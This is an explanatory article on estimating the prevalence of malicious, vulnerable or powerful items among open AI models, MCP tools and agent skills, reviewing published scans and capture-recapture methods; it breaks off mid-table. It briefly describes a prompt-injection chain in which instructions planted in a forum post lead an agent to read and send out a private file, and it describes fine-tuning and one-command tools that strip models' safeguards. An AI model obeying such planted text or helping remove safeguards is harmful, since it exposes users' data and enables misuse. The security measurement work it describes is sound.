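# Estimating how common dangerous capabilities are in open AI models, tools and plugins

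## What is being counted, and why a scan does not give a prevalence

The prevalence of dangerous items in an open AI ecosystem is the share of its published models, tools and plugins that meet a stated definition of dangerous. An ecosystem is open when anyone can publish to it or download from it, usually with no review beforehand. Security companies, academics and government institutes scan these ecosystems and publish counts of the dangerous items they find. These counts help with removing dangerous items, but they are a poor guide to prevalence because every scan leaves some items unchecked and misjudges some of those it checks.

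Statisticians faced this difficulty long before AI. Biologists wanted to estimate the number of fish in a lake from a few netfuls, and human rights groups wanted to estimate the number of people killed in a war from several partial lists of victims. Capture-recapture, which grew out of such problems, estimates a population's size from the overlap between incomplete lists. When it uses several lists that nobody made for the purpose, it is called multiple-systems estimation. A random audit estimates the same number by having experts carefully judge a random sample of items. All of these methods require deciding first what to count.

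### What people publish, and where

"Open" usually means less for a model than it does for software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses "open model" to mean one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The main place to publish them is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page lists 3,192,960 models. The company's own figures, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, show that its public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026.

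An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, and a tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches the web, sends an email or moves money. The dominant open standard for offering tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI applications with outside tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools through MCP. Agent Skills, the skill format's own site, describes a skill as a folder with a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, which the agent reads when a task seems to call for them. The folder may also include scripts and reference material. A plugin is a package of such components, and according to OpenAI's *MCP server* documentation it may contain an MCP server or only skills.

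People find all this in public catalogues called registries. ClawHub, for example, lists skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced an official MCP registry, which lists self-reported information from server maintainers. Community members can report entries that contain spam or malicious code, or that impersonate a legitimate service, and the registry's maintainers then remove them. Entries therefore become public before anyone reviews them, and some may never be reviewed.

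### Three meanings of dangerous

People call an agent's tool dangerous when it is malicious, vulnerable or powerful. A malicious tool is one its publisher made to harm the user, such as a tool that promises weather forecasts but secretly sends the user's passwords to its publisher. A vulnerable tool can cause harm through a flaw its publisher did not intend. For example, a tool meant to read files from a project folder may have a bug that lets an outsider make it read files elsewhere on the disk. A powerful tool works as it should, but somebody, or the agent itself, could do great damage with it. Tools that run any command on the computer or make payments are powerful in this sense, and so is a capable model whose safeguards someone has removed.

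Malice, vulnerability and power each require different proof. To call an item malicious, an analyst has to find the harmful behaviour and rule out a mistake, by reading the code, running it in isolation and following where the data goes. The natural proof of a vulnerability is an attack that works against a particular version in a particular setup. An item's power depends on what it can do once installed, which its published text does not fully determine. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, notes that the same skill can have different capabilities on different host systems.

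Mixing these meanings can change a prevalence estimate from a few per cent to nearly all items. Xiong and Zhang ran a pattern-matching detector over 64,324 readable skills and found textual evidence of at least one privileged capability, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials, in 85.06% of them. That is a fair first measure of how many skills involve privileged capabilities, but it would be absurd as a measure of malice, since most useful items have powerful capabilities too. The study's human reviewers followed the rule that "Sensitive capability alone does not justify a flag". *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of public MCP tools, also distinguishes a wide range of possible actions, which makes harm possible, from harm itself.

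### Capabilities that a test does not bring out

Counting models has an added difficulty, because ordinary testing can miss an ability that a model has. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The released version of the company's open model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one free-response biology test because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and for solving biology problems with a web browser. After this training, it scored higher than the human experts on that test but stayed below them on debugging laboratory protocols. Some of the general improvement came from the model no longer refusing, and some came from new skill.

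Wallace and colleagues imitated an adversary with technical expertise and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Nobody will do that for three million models. A mass scan will test each model as published, with a fixed set of prompts, and a model that does not show a dangerous ability under those conditions may still have it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the point into a formula. Let *y*ₜ be the highest level of danger that a system can really reach at time *t*, on a single scale, and let *ŷ* be the highest level that any test has shown it to reach. Tests for levels above *y*ₜ fail by assumption, so *ŷ* can never exceed *y*ₜ. Below *y*ₜ, detection happens at a rate *r*(*u*), which is high where evaluators have good tests for level *u* and low where they have few. The probability that the estimate comes out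 at or below some level *y* is then

F(*y*) = exp( −∫ *r*(*u*) d*u* ), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

With an invented rate of 0.5 per unit of danger, constant along the scale, a system two units above a threshold has a probability of exp(−1), about 37%, of appearing not to have crossed it. On a long scale, the estimate is two units too low on average. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real rates are hard to obtain, so the formula cannot be used to correct a scan, but it does imply that the error is an underestimate. This assumes that tests do not overstate a system's ability, which is sound when a test demands a working result but less so for multiple-choice questions, where a weak model can guess. With that reservation, a count of powerful models based on capability tests is a lower bound, provided that the scanner raises no false alarms.

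### A fraction with two unknowns

Prevalence is *D* / *N*, where *N* is the number of items in the frame and *D* is the number of those items that meet the definition of dangerous. The frame is the full set of items that the prevalence describes, such as every public skill in one registry on one date. An item is one published model, tool, server, plugin or skill, with copies merged and counted once.

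Within a single registry, *N* may be close to known, but it depends on the date. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings when they crawled ClawHub on 22 June 2026, and reconstructed a count of 33,399 for 20 March, so a prevalence for "ClawHub in spring 2026" could use either number as its denominator. For MCP servers as a whole, there is no agreed total. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports over 21,000 servers in the directory MCP.so and over 23,000 in another, Glama, and neither includes the servers that companies keep for internal use. Stein made four defensible exclusions, each of which changed *N*: duplicates, GitHub projects without a single star (a user's mark of approval), entries that turned out not to be servers, and servers that did not clearly describe their tools. Together, these reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers.

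*D* is harder still. Two counts of "uncensored" models, which answer what a safety-trained model refuses, show how widely results can differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, a little under 1.7%. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 3,471 originals published on the same site between January 2024 and early March 2026. That is less than 0.15% of the 2.43 million or more public models the site held by then.

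The two percentages measure different things, so the more than tenfold drop from one to the other does not show that the problem shrank. One is a share of language models and the other is a share of models of all kinds. 10a Labs left out older releases and counted repackaged copies separately. The definitions differ too. 10a Labs counted only models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately altered, whereas the earliest entries in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* include GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which never had safety training to remove.

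### Unreached, missed and wrongly flagged

Even with the frame and the definition fixed, the number of flags from a scan differs from *D* for three separate reasons.

The scan never reached some items. 10a Labs found its candidates mainly by searching for keywords (43 strong terms and 12 that needed context) and by going through everything from 15 prolific publishers. Both methods could easily miss an uncensored model with a bland name from an unknown account. In ClawHub, where the crawl covered the whole list, 851 skills still had files that the privilege detector could not read. Xiong and Zhang recorded those as unknown, whereas many scans would treat them as clean.

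Other dangerous items the scanner examined and left alone. The measure of this is sensitivity, the share of dangerous items that a scanner flags. (Bova and colleagues use "test sensitivity" for their rate *r*, which is a different quantity.) Then there are the harmless items that it flagged. Specificity is the share of harmless items that a scanner leaves unflagged, and a specificity that sounds excellent can still bury the true finds. If a scanner examines *n* items, of which *d* are dangerous, the number of flags to expect is

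flags = sensitivity × *d* + (1 − specificity) × (*n* − *d*).

If a scanner with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 10,000 items, 100 of which are dangerous, it flags 60 dangerous items and 495 harmless ones. It flags 5.6% of the items, although only 1% are dangerous. About nine in ten flags are wrong, and the scanner misses 40 dangerous items. False alarms raise the count, while missed items and items the scan never reached lower it. These errors may cancel out, giving a correct total even though many of the flagged items are harmless.

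### Units and weights

The count in 10a Labs' data also depends on the choice of unit. Its search produced 17,727 candidate repositories, and an AI classifier kept 12,360 of them: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies for running on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets. The relevant count is 12,360 for taking down repositories and 3,471 for measuring how often people strip a model of its safeguards. For suspending accounts, it is the number of publishers who made the originals, which is at least 1,055.

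Converting a prevalence per tool into a prevalence per server also requires knowing how the dangerous tools cluster. Stein's 19,388 servers hold 177,436 tools, about nine each. Suppose that 1% of tools are dangerous. If they are scattered at random, a server with nine tools has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, of containing at least one. If each server is instead either wholly dangerous or wholly harmless, 1% of nine-tool servers are affected. Versions also matter, because a publisher can add malicious code to the fourth version of a skill that was harmless in the first three, and 41.32% of the ClawHub listings had more than one version.

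A prevalence per item counts a skill with ten users the same as a skill with a million. To measure the risk to users, it makes more sense to use the prevalence per download, which is the downloads of dangerous items divided by all downloads. The two can differ widely because downloads are so unevenly distributed. The top 10% of ClawHub's skills took 46.93% of downloads and the top 1% took 21.36%, while the bottom half shared 18.79%. If 1% of skills were malicious, they would account for more than a fifth of all downloads if they were the most popular skills, but about 0.4% if they were typical of the bottom half. Downloads are even more concentrated on Hugging Face, where 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

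Powerful tools make up a larger share of downloads than of the tools available. Stein classes 36.0% of the MCP tools as action tools, which change something outside the agent instead of only reading or analysing it, and these account for 64.8% of downloads. The download figure covers only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to download records. Each download is an installation, which may lead to many uses or none. Per-download figures are better than per-item figures for judging exposure, but they do not measure harm.

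### One scan, three prevalences

In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 skills, a scanner can read 800 and flags 60 of them. Reviewers check all 60 and confirm that 40 are malicious. The definition, the unit and the date are fixed, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The flag rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%, but it is not an estimate of prevalence. The prevalence also depends on how many malicious skills are among the 740 that the scanner passed and the 200 that it could not read.

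| Assumption | Malicious among the 800 read | Malicious among the 200 unread | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner missed nothing, and the unread skills are harmless | 40 | 0 | 4% |
| The scanner caught half, and the unread skills are like the others | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| The scanner caught half, and half of the unread skills are malicious | 80 | 100 | 18% |

The last row is plausible because a publisher with something to hide has a reason to make a skill unreadable. The scan's output is the same in all three rows, so to choose between them, someone has to open a random sample of the unflagged and unread skills, or find a second list of malicious skills and check how many of the 40 are on it.

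## What scans of models, tools and skills have reported

In scans published in 2025 and 2026, the reported share of dangerous items ranged from 0.04% to 86%. The results differ mostly because the researchers defined "dangerous" differently, examined different items and required different amounts of proof.

### Models

Some model formats, notably Python's pickle format, can run code while a model loads, so a publisher can hide an attack in what looks like a file of weights. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked for such attacks by loading and running 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their system recorded what each model did to the computer and compared the record with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. It caught 41 malicious models, or 0.04%. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine,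 had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. Ali and Case report no malicious models among the 30,000 they ran from ModelScope and the 10,000 from Kaggle, two other sharing sites. The method misses code that does nothing malicious while it is being monitored.

Ali and Case note that an earlier system, MalHug, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. That is 0.013%, a third of the rate Ali and Case found. MalHug looked for suspicious code without running the models, so comparing the two rates cannot establish whether malicious files have become more common.

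Counting risky formats instead of actual attacks gives a much higher figure. *PickleBall* (2025) found pickle models in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, more than a thousand times the share in which Ali and Case found actual attacks.

The newest count of models with their safeguards removed is by 10a Labs, which found 3,471 originals up to early March 2026. The count was already going out of date when it was published, because new originals were appearing faster. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, and production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. Roughly 44% of the originals therefore date from the last four and a half months of a 26-month period. The count also changes when models are taken down. One account with 936 repackaged copies has disappeared from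 Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data.

Neither kind of count measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that directly, but only on a few models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on hacking tasks, and puts the open ones 4 to 7 months behind. This helps show how dangerous the strongest open model is, but not how many of the other three million models could do similar things.

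### Tools

Stein's census covers 177,436 public MCP tools from GitHub and the registry Smithery, created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model classified the tools by what they do, and 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100. They agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months, largely because developers started using tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

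The download trend is imprecise because downloads are recorded per server, and Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installs a server for its one reading tool, its nine unused action tools still add nine uses to the count. The shift towards action is large enough that it is probably real.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, also counted capabilities, but only those useful for a particular attack. An attacker plants instructions in a forum post. An agent reads the post with one tool, follows the instructions to open a private file with another, and sends the contents away with a third. The researchers counted a tool as exploitable if it could do at least one of these jobs. They used an AI model to screen the descriptions of 12,230 tools, and it flagged 5,666 (46%). After they ran the tools in a real AI application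 and three reviewers checked the logs, 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) remained. These belonged to 370 of the 1,360 servers (27.2%).

Many of those tools are merely powerful, as any tool that reads files is. They also tend to cluster on the same servers. If the 8.7% were spread randomly across servers with nine tools each, about 56% of servers would have at least one, twice the share that Zhao and colleagues found.

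Studies have found vulnerabilities in anywhere from most MCP servers to less than 1% of them. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran code-analysis programs over 222 servers written in Python and found at least one known type of weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted a flaw only if a working attack confirmed it. Its system searched 39,884 repositories for three types of flaw and, for each suspected flaw, tried to write a request that would lead an AI agent to trigger it. This confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which would affect 0.27% of the repositories if each were in a different one.

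Sun and colleagues' system missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers in a test set, or 7.7%, but the same system had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of them. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%. Somebody had already found and published the flaws in those 63, so they may be easier to detect than average.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro had an agent based on Google's Gemini read the code of about 19,000 MCP server repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. They then told the same model to be critical and to remove hallucinations and unproven cases, which cut about one report in seven and left just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of the 438 as exploitable, or about 4% of the sample.

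Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the repositories, or 4%, are vulnerable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They multiply 93/2,287, a rate per report, by 19,000, the number of repositories, so the units do not match. Applied to the 15,000 reports, the same rate gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerable repositories would be smaller still, because the 93 confirmed cases came from 68 repositories. Scaling up those 68 gives about 450 (2.4%) at most, since further cases would often fall in repositories already counted.

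All these figures assume that Claude Haiku discarded no reports of real vulnerabilities. The upper end of Oliveira and Fiser's range allows for it having missed 40% of the real vulnerabilities, but that percentage is a guess. Nobody checked a sample of the 1,849 reports it discarded.

### Skills

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering. Two scanners picked out candidates. One matched suspicious patterns in code and instructions, and the other, LLM-Guard, looked for things like manipulative text and hidden passwords. A language model then judged the candidates, and the study classified 8,126 skills (26.1%) as vulnerable. Its definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that merely could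 enable harm, such as not specifying which version of another package to install. The severe patterns, which the researchers think strongly suggest malice, appeared in 5.2% of skills.

This is one of the few scans whose errors were properly tested. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing the system's results. After weighting for how they drew the sample, 84.5% of the system's flags were correct, and it had flagged 83.8% of the vulnerable skills. Correcting the headline rate of 26.1% for false flags and missed skills gives 26.1% × 0.845 / 0.838, or 26.3%. The two kinds of error almost cancel, so the headline rate is a reasonable estimate for that very broad definition. Allowing for the language model's inconsistency between runs, Liu and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

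A month later, a team with several of the same members searched the same two marketplaces for malicious skills only. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with 98,380 skills, of which 4,287 matched a suspicious pattern. They ran each of the 4,287 in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two reviewers confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380.

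The 157 confirmed cases are well supported, since the marketplaces later removed every one, but the prevalence is much less certain. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classed 1.9% as missed attacks, a rate that would add about 80 malicious skills across all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test. If all of those were malicious too, the prevalence would be about 4.2%, some 26 times the headline figure. They are surely not all malicious, but the researchers did not determine how many are. They also assumed that the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were probably harmless.

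The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) reported that 534 of them (13.4%) had at least one critical issue. They confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious by hand but ran out of time to review the rest of the flags, so 1.9% is a minimum. Their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but those skills came from among the ones the scan had flagged, so this figure doesn't show how many malicious skills the scan missed.

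*MalSkills* (2026) has the broadest coverage, with 150,108 skills from seven registries. Its scanner flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to check their listings.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Date of data or publication | Frame | What counted | How the researchers judged it | Rate |
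|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case | Uploads of March–May 2026 | 105,000 Hugging Face models | Malicious behaviour when run | Automatic record of behaviour | 0.04% |
| 10a Labs | January 2024–March 2026 | Hugging Face, by keyword and publisher | Safeguards deliberately removed | GPT-5 classifier | 3,471 originals, under 0.15% of the site |
| Stein | November 2024–February 2026 | 177,436 public MCP tools | Ability to act | AI classifier, with 14 people checking samples | 36% of tools, 65% of downloads |
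| Zhao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 12,230 tools on 1,360 ready-to-run MCP servers | Ability useful in a data theft | Running the tools, then three reviewers | 8.7% of tools, 27.2% of servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Published 2026 | 222 Python MCP servers | Any known type of code weakness | Code analysis with some AI checking | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues | Published 2026 | 39,884 MCP repositories | Three types of exploitable flaw | A working attack | 0.27% at most |
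| Oliveira and Fiser | Undated, after October 2025 | About 19,000 MCP repositories | Exploitable flaw | Three AI passes, then people | 4.1% of sampled reports |
| Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | December 2025 | 31,132 skills, two marketplaces | Malice, carelessness or risky pattern | AI classifier, tested on 200 skills | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, malware study | January 2026 | 98,380 skills, same marketplaces | Intentional abuse | Running the skills, then two reviewers | 0.16% |
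| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | 3,984 skills, mainly ClawHub | Critical issue; confirmed malice | Scanner; manual review of some flags | 13.4%; 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | Published March 2026 | 150,108 skills, seven registries | Malice | Manual review of all 620 flags | 0.27% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The two studies by Liu and colleagues are the best evidence that reported rates vary because of differing definitions. They covered the same marketplaces a month apart and found rates of 26.1% in December and 0.16% in January, a ratio of about 160. The marketplaces grew in between, but that cannot explain much of the difference. Even if every added skill had been harmless, the 8,126 skills found vulnerable in December would still have made up 8% of the January total.

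The same thing happens within a single study, where the items and date are the same. In Snyk's data, 36.8% of skills have an issue below the critical level, 13.4% have a critical one, and 1.9% are confirmed as malicious. Zhao and colleagues' rate falls from 46% based on reading tools' descriptions to 8.7% based on running the tools. Part of the drop comes from the test setting, because some tools depend on outside services that the researchers could not control.

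Reported rates also depend on the sampling frame, especially on whether it includes removed items. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills in December because their repositories no longer existed, and acknowledge that malicious skills are probably over-represented among them. Snyk used a historical copy of ClawHub that includes skills the registry had already taken down, so its rate covers everything published there up to 3 February 2026. A user choosing a skill that day faced a lower risk, since only 8 of the 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available when Snyk published.

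Detectors can disagree widely on the same items. Sun and colleagues tried two other scanners on their 130 vulnerable servers and on 130 that experts had judged free of the three types of flaw. Cisco's scanner missed 73.1% of the vulnerable servers and flagged 24.6% of the servers judged free of those flaws. MCPSafetyScanner missed 63.8% and flagged 43.1%. At Cisco's false-alarm rate, a scan of all 39,884 repositories would produce about 9,800 false alarms, compared with the 106 vulnerabilities that Sun and colleagues confirmed. The comparison is a little unfair because both scanners also look for other problems, so some of their "false" alarms may be correct by their own definitions.

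Scanners for malicious model files also vary widely in how many they detect. Of the 41 models that Ali and Case found, ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. If Ali and Case had used ModelScan alone, they would have found 12 of the 41 and might have reported a prevalence of 0.01%.

Differences between studies' rates can plausibly reflect real differences only when the studies count roughly the same thing. For skills that a person has confirmed as malicious, the rates are 0.16% on the two marketplaces in January, 0.27% across seven registries and 1.9% on ClawHub in February. ClawHub may well have been worse, because Snyk scanned it during a coordinated malware campaign there, whereas skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly index code that people have put on GitHub. But these studies also used different detectors and treated removed skills differently, so the twelvefold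 gap between ClawHub and the two marketplaces doesn't measure how much worse ClawHub was.

### Multiplying a rate by a registry's size

A rate from one registry is often the only one available, but it may not hold for another. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the web version of Snyk's report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues say that 13.4% of skills had critical issues and that another registry, skills.sh, now lists more than a million skills. They do not multiply the two figures, and they warn that their data make it difficult to compare the registries. For a million skills, the 13.4% rate would give 134,000 with critical issues, and the rate of confirmed malice would give 19,000 malicious skills.

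Multiplying the prevalence of malicious skills in one registry by the size of another gives the correct count for the second only if both have the same prevalence, and a scan of the first registry cannot test that. Equal prevalence requires the two registries to attract malicious publishers at the same rate, remove their work equally fast and count copies in the same way. ClawHub's rate dates from February and the figure of a million skills is from later, so the estimate also requires that nothing relevant changed in between.

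Estimates of how many skills in a million are malicious differ by a factor of twelve depending on the source. The malware study by Liu and colleagues implies 1,600, *MalSkills* implies 2,700 and Snyk implies 19,000. Snyk's only direct evidence about skills.sh is that none of the 100 most-used skills there had a critical issue. Even if those 100 had been chosen at random, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Because they are the most popular skills, they provide very little evidence about the other million.

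Liu and colleagues applied one procedure to two marketplaces in the same month, which allows a rare check on whether the rate in one marketplace predicts the rate in another. They confirmed 21 malicious skills among 25,187 on skills.rest (0.08%) and 136 among 73,193 on skillsmp.com (0.19%). At the skills.rest rate, skillsmp.com would have had 61, less than half the number they found. The gap is due to a single publisher, which had put 85 malicious skills on skillsmp.com, all from one template and each imitating a different brand. Without them, the rate there is 0.07%, slightly below that of skills.rest.

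Malicious skills generally seem to come in batches. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. It attributes the pattern to a few large campaigns. The prevalence of malicious skills in a registry therefore depends on whether one or two prolific attackers chose it, and a confidence interval that treats every skill as an independent draw will be much too narrow.

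The same problem arises over time within one registry. When Liu and colleagues refreshed their January data later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Scaling up the 157 malicious ones in proportion gives nearly 2,000. But the marketplaces had removed all 157 by then, so this estimate assumes that new attackers had arrived as fast as other publishers.

### Which scans publish an overlap

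Capture-recapture doesn't require a rate taken from elsewhere, but it does require the number of items that two or more lists share, which most of these studies do not publish. Zhao and colleagues gathered servers from three sources, and the numbers they give for each (784, 310 and 266) add up to exactly 1,360 because they had already removed the duplicates. That is the right way to count servers, but the number of duplicates was the overlap that capture-recapture requires. Snyk notes that some of its malicious skills follow patterns that another team had already reported, but does not say how many. Sun and colleagues' list contains only previously unknown flaws, so it cannot overlap with the public record.

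Two curated lists contributed 841 and 781 MCP servers to Stein's census. Together they contain 1,366 different servers, so 256 appear on both. That overlap could help to estimate how many MCP servers exist, but not how many are dangerous. Ali and Case report how many of their 41 malicious models each rival scanner caught. Estimating the total number of malicious models from this would also require knowing how many each rival found that Ali and Case's system missed.

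Only the vulnerability study by Liu and colleagues reports the complete overlap between two detectors. Their pattern-matching scanner alone flagged 11,575 skills, LLM-Guard alone flagged 1,144, and both flagged 128. If the two had flagged skills independently, both would have flagged about 478. The smaller overlap suggests that they were looking for different things, mostly risky code for the scanner and suspicious language for LLM-Guard. These counts are also raw flags, many of which the later stage rejected. Fuller data exist for three scanners that covered ClawHub and five that covered skills.sh.

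## Two overlapping lists: the basic estimate

If two lists of dangerous items share most of their entries, probably few such items are missing from both, but if they share almost none, probably many are. The oldest form of capture-recapture estimates the number missing from both, using only the length of each list and the number of entries they share.

### From an overlap to a total

Suppose one team finds 100 malicious skills in a registry, another team finds 80, and 20 skills are on both lists. If the second list is a fair sample of all the malicious skills in the registry, the first team should have found about the same share of that list as of the total. It found 20 of the 80, or a quarter, so its 100 skills are about a quarter of the total, which is therefore about 400.

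In general, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the lists, *m* the overlap and *N* the unknown total. A fair sample means that *m* / *n*₂ is close to *n*₁ / *N*, and solving for *N* gives

*N̂* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, named after C. G. J. Petersen, who studied plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln, who estimated the number of waterfowl from ringed birds in 1930. Biologists have to mark the animals in the first catch to recognise them in the second, but people can be matched by name and software by the content of its files. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) gives the example of the police and a charity that each record possible victims of modern slavery.

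The same reasoning gives the unseen cell, the number of skills on neither list. The two teams have 20 skills in common, 80 that only the first found and 60 that only the second found. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) derives the estimate from the odds that a skill is on the second list, which should be the same whether or not it is on the first. Among the first team's skills, those odds are 20 to 80. Among skills the first team missed, they are 60 to the unseen number, so the unseen number must be 80 × 60 / 20 = 240. Adding the 160 skills the teams found gives 400 again.

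### Small overlaps and the interval

Dividing by the overlap causes trouble when the overlap is small. One shared item where chance would usually give two doubles the estimate, and no shared items make it infinite. Chapman's version adds one to each count:

*N̂* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

For the two teams this gives 389. The usual formula for its variance is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)].

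The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 64. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 264 to 513.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies these formulas to two automatic searches of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common, so together they found 75 different markets. Chapman's version estimates a total of 91, with an interval of 78 to 104, which gives a prevalence of 4.5%. The study uses this estimate only to diagnose what the searches miss, because the estimate will be too low if the two searches tend to find the same markets.

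An interval of equal length on both sides is also misleading when few items are shared. Mirzaee, Malekpour and Kalirad (2026), in *The Exact Hypergeometric Posterior Method for Accurate Inference of Population Size*, compare such approximations with exact calculations. If the second list is a random draw of *n*₂ items from *N*, the probability of an overlap of *m* is

P(*m* | *N*) = C(*n*₁, *m*) × C(*N* − *n*₁, *n*₂ − *m*) / C(*N*, *n*₂),

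where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The total that makes the observed overlap most probable is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, rounded down, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is also the maximum-likelihood one. An exact interval contains every total under which the observed overlap would not be surprising. In all four of these cases from Mirzaee and colleagues, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 1,000:

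| First list | Second list | Overlap | Chapman's estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 555 | 229 to 39,552 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 858 | 472 to 2,969 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 926 | 590 to 1,997 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 | 991 | 840 to 1,242 |

With ten shared items, the symmetrical interval would end at 1,394, about 600 below the exact upper limit. With only one shared item, the data barely limit how large the total could be, and Chapman's version of the estimate is also unreliable. For lists of 100 and 10 from a population of 1,000, it averages about 690. The total number of skills in the registry sets a maximum for the number of malicious ones, but Mirzaee and colleagues found that with a single shared item, the upper limit depends mainly on the maximum the analyst chooses.

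### Five assumptions

None of these intervals allows for the second list being anything other than a fair sample. Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, repeat the five assumptions that an international group of epidemiologists set out in 1995. For published AI items they amount to this:

1. The population is closed, so no items appear or disappear between the first list and the second.
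2. Matching is exact. The analyst recognises every item that is on both lists and never takes two different items for one.
3. There are no false entries, so every item on either list really belongs to the population.
4. The lists are independent. Being on one makes an item neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
5. Visibility is equal on at least one list, meaning that this list is as likely to include any one item as any other.

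Failed matches and false entries both usually make the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to match 5 of the 20 shared skills in the example, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. If 20 of the second team's 80 skills are harmless and the first team did not list them, the estimate should be 300 instead of 400.

Independence is the hardest of the five to secure, and two lists are not enough to test whether it holds. They provide three counts (on both, only on the first, only on the second), and the estimate uses all three to calculate the total and the share of it that each list covers, so none is left to test independence.

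### How dependence moves the estimate

The reach of a list is the share of the population that it contains. If the lists have reaches *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a share *p*₁₂ of the population is on both, the expected counts are *Np*₁, *Np*₂ and *Np*₁₂. Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives

*N̂* ≈ *N* × *p*₁*p*₂ / *p*₁₂.

For independent lists *p*₁₂ equals *p*₁*p*₂, and the estimate is right. Otherwise it is wrong by the ratio of the two. With 1,000 items and two lists that each reach half of them, the results are:

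| Share on both lists | Items seen | Truly unseen | Estimated unseen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (identical lists) | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
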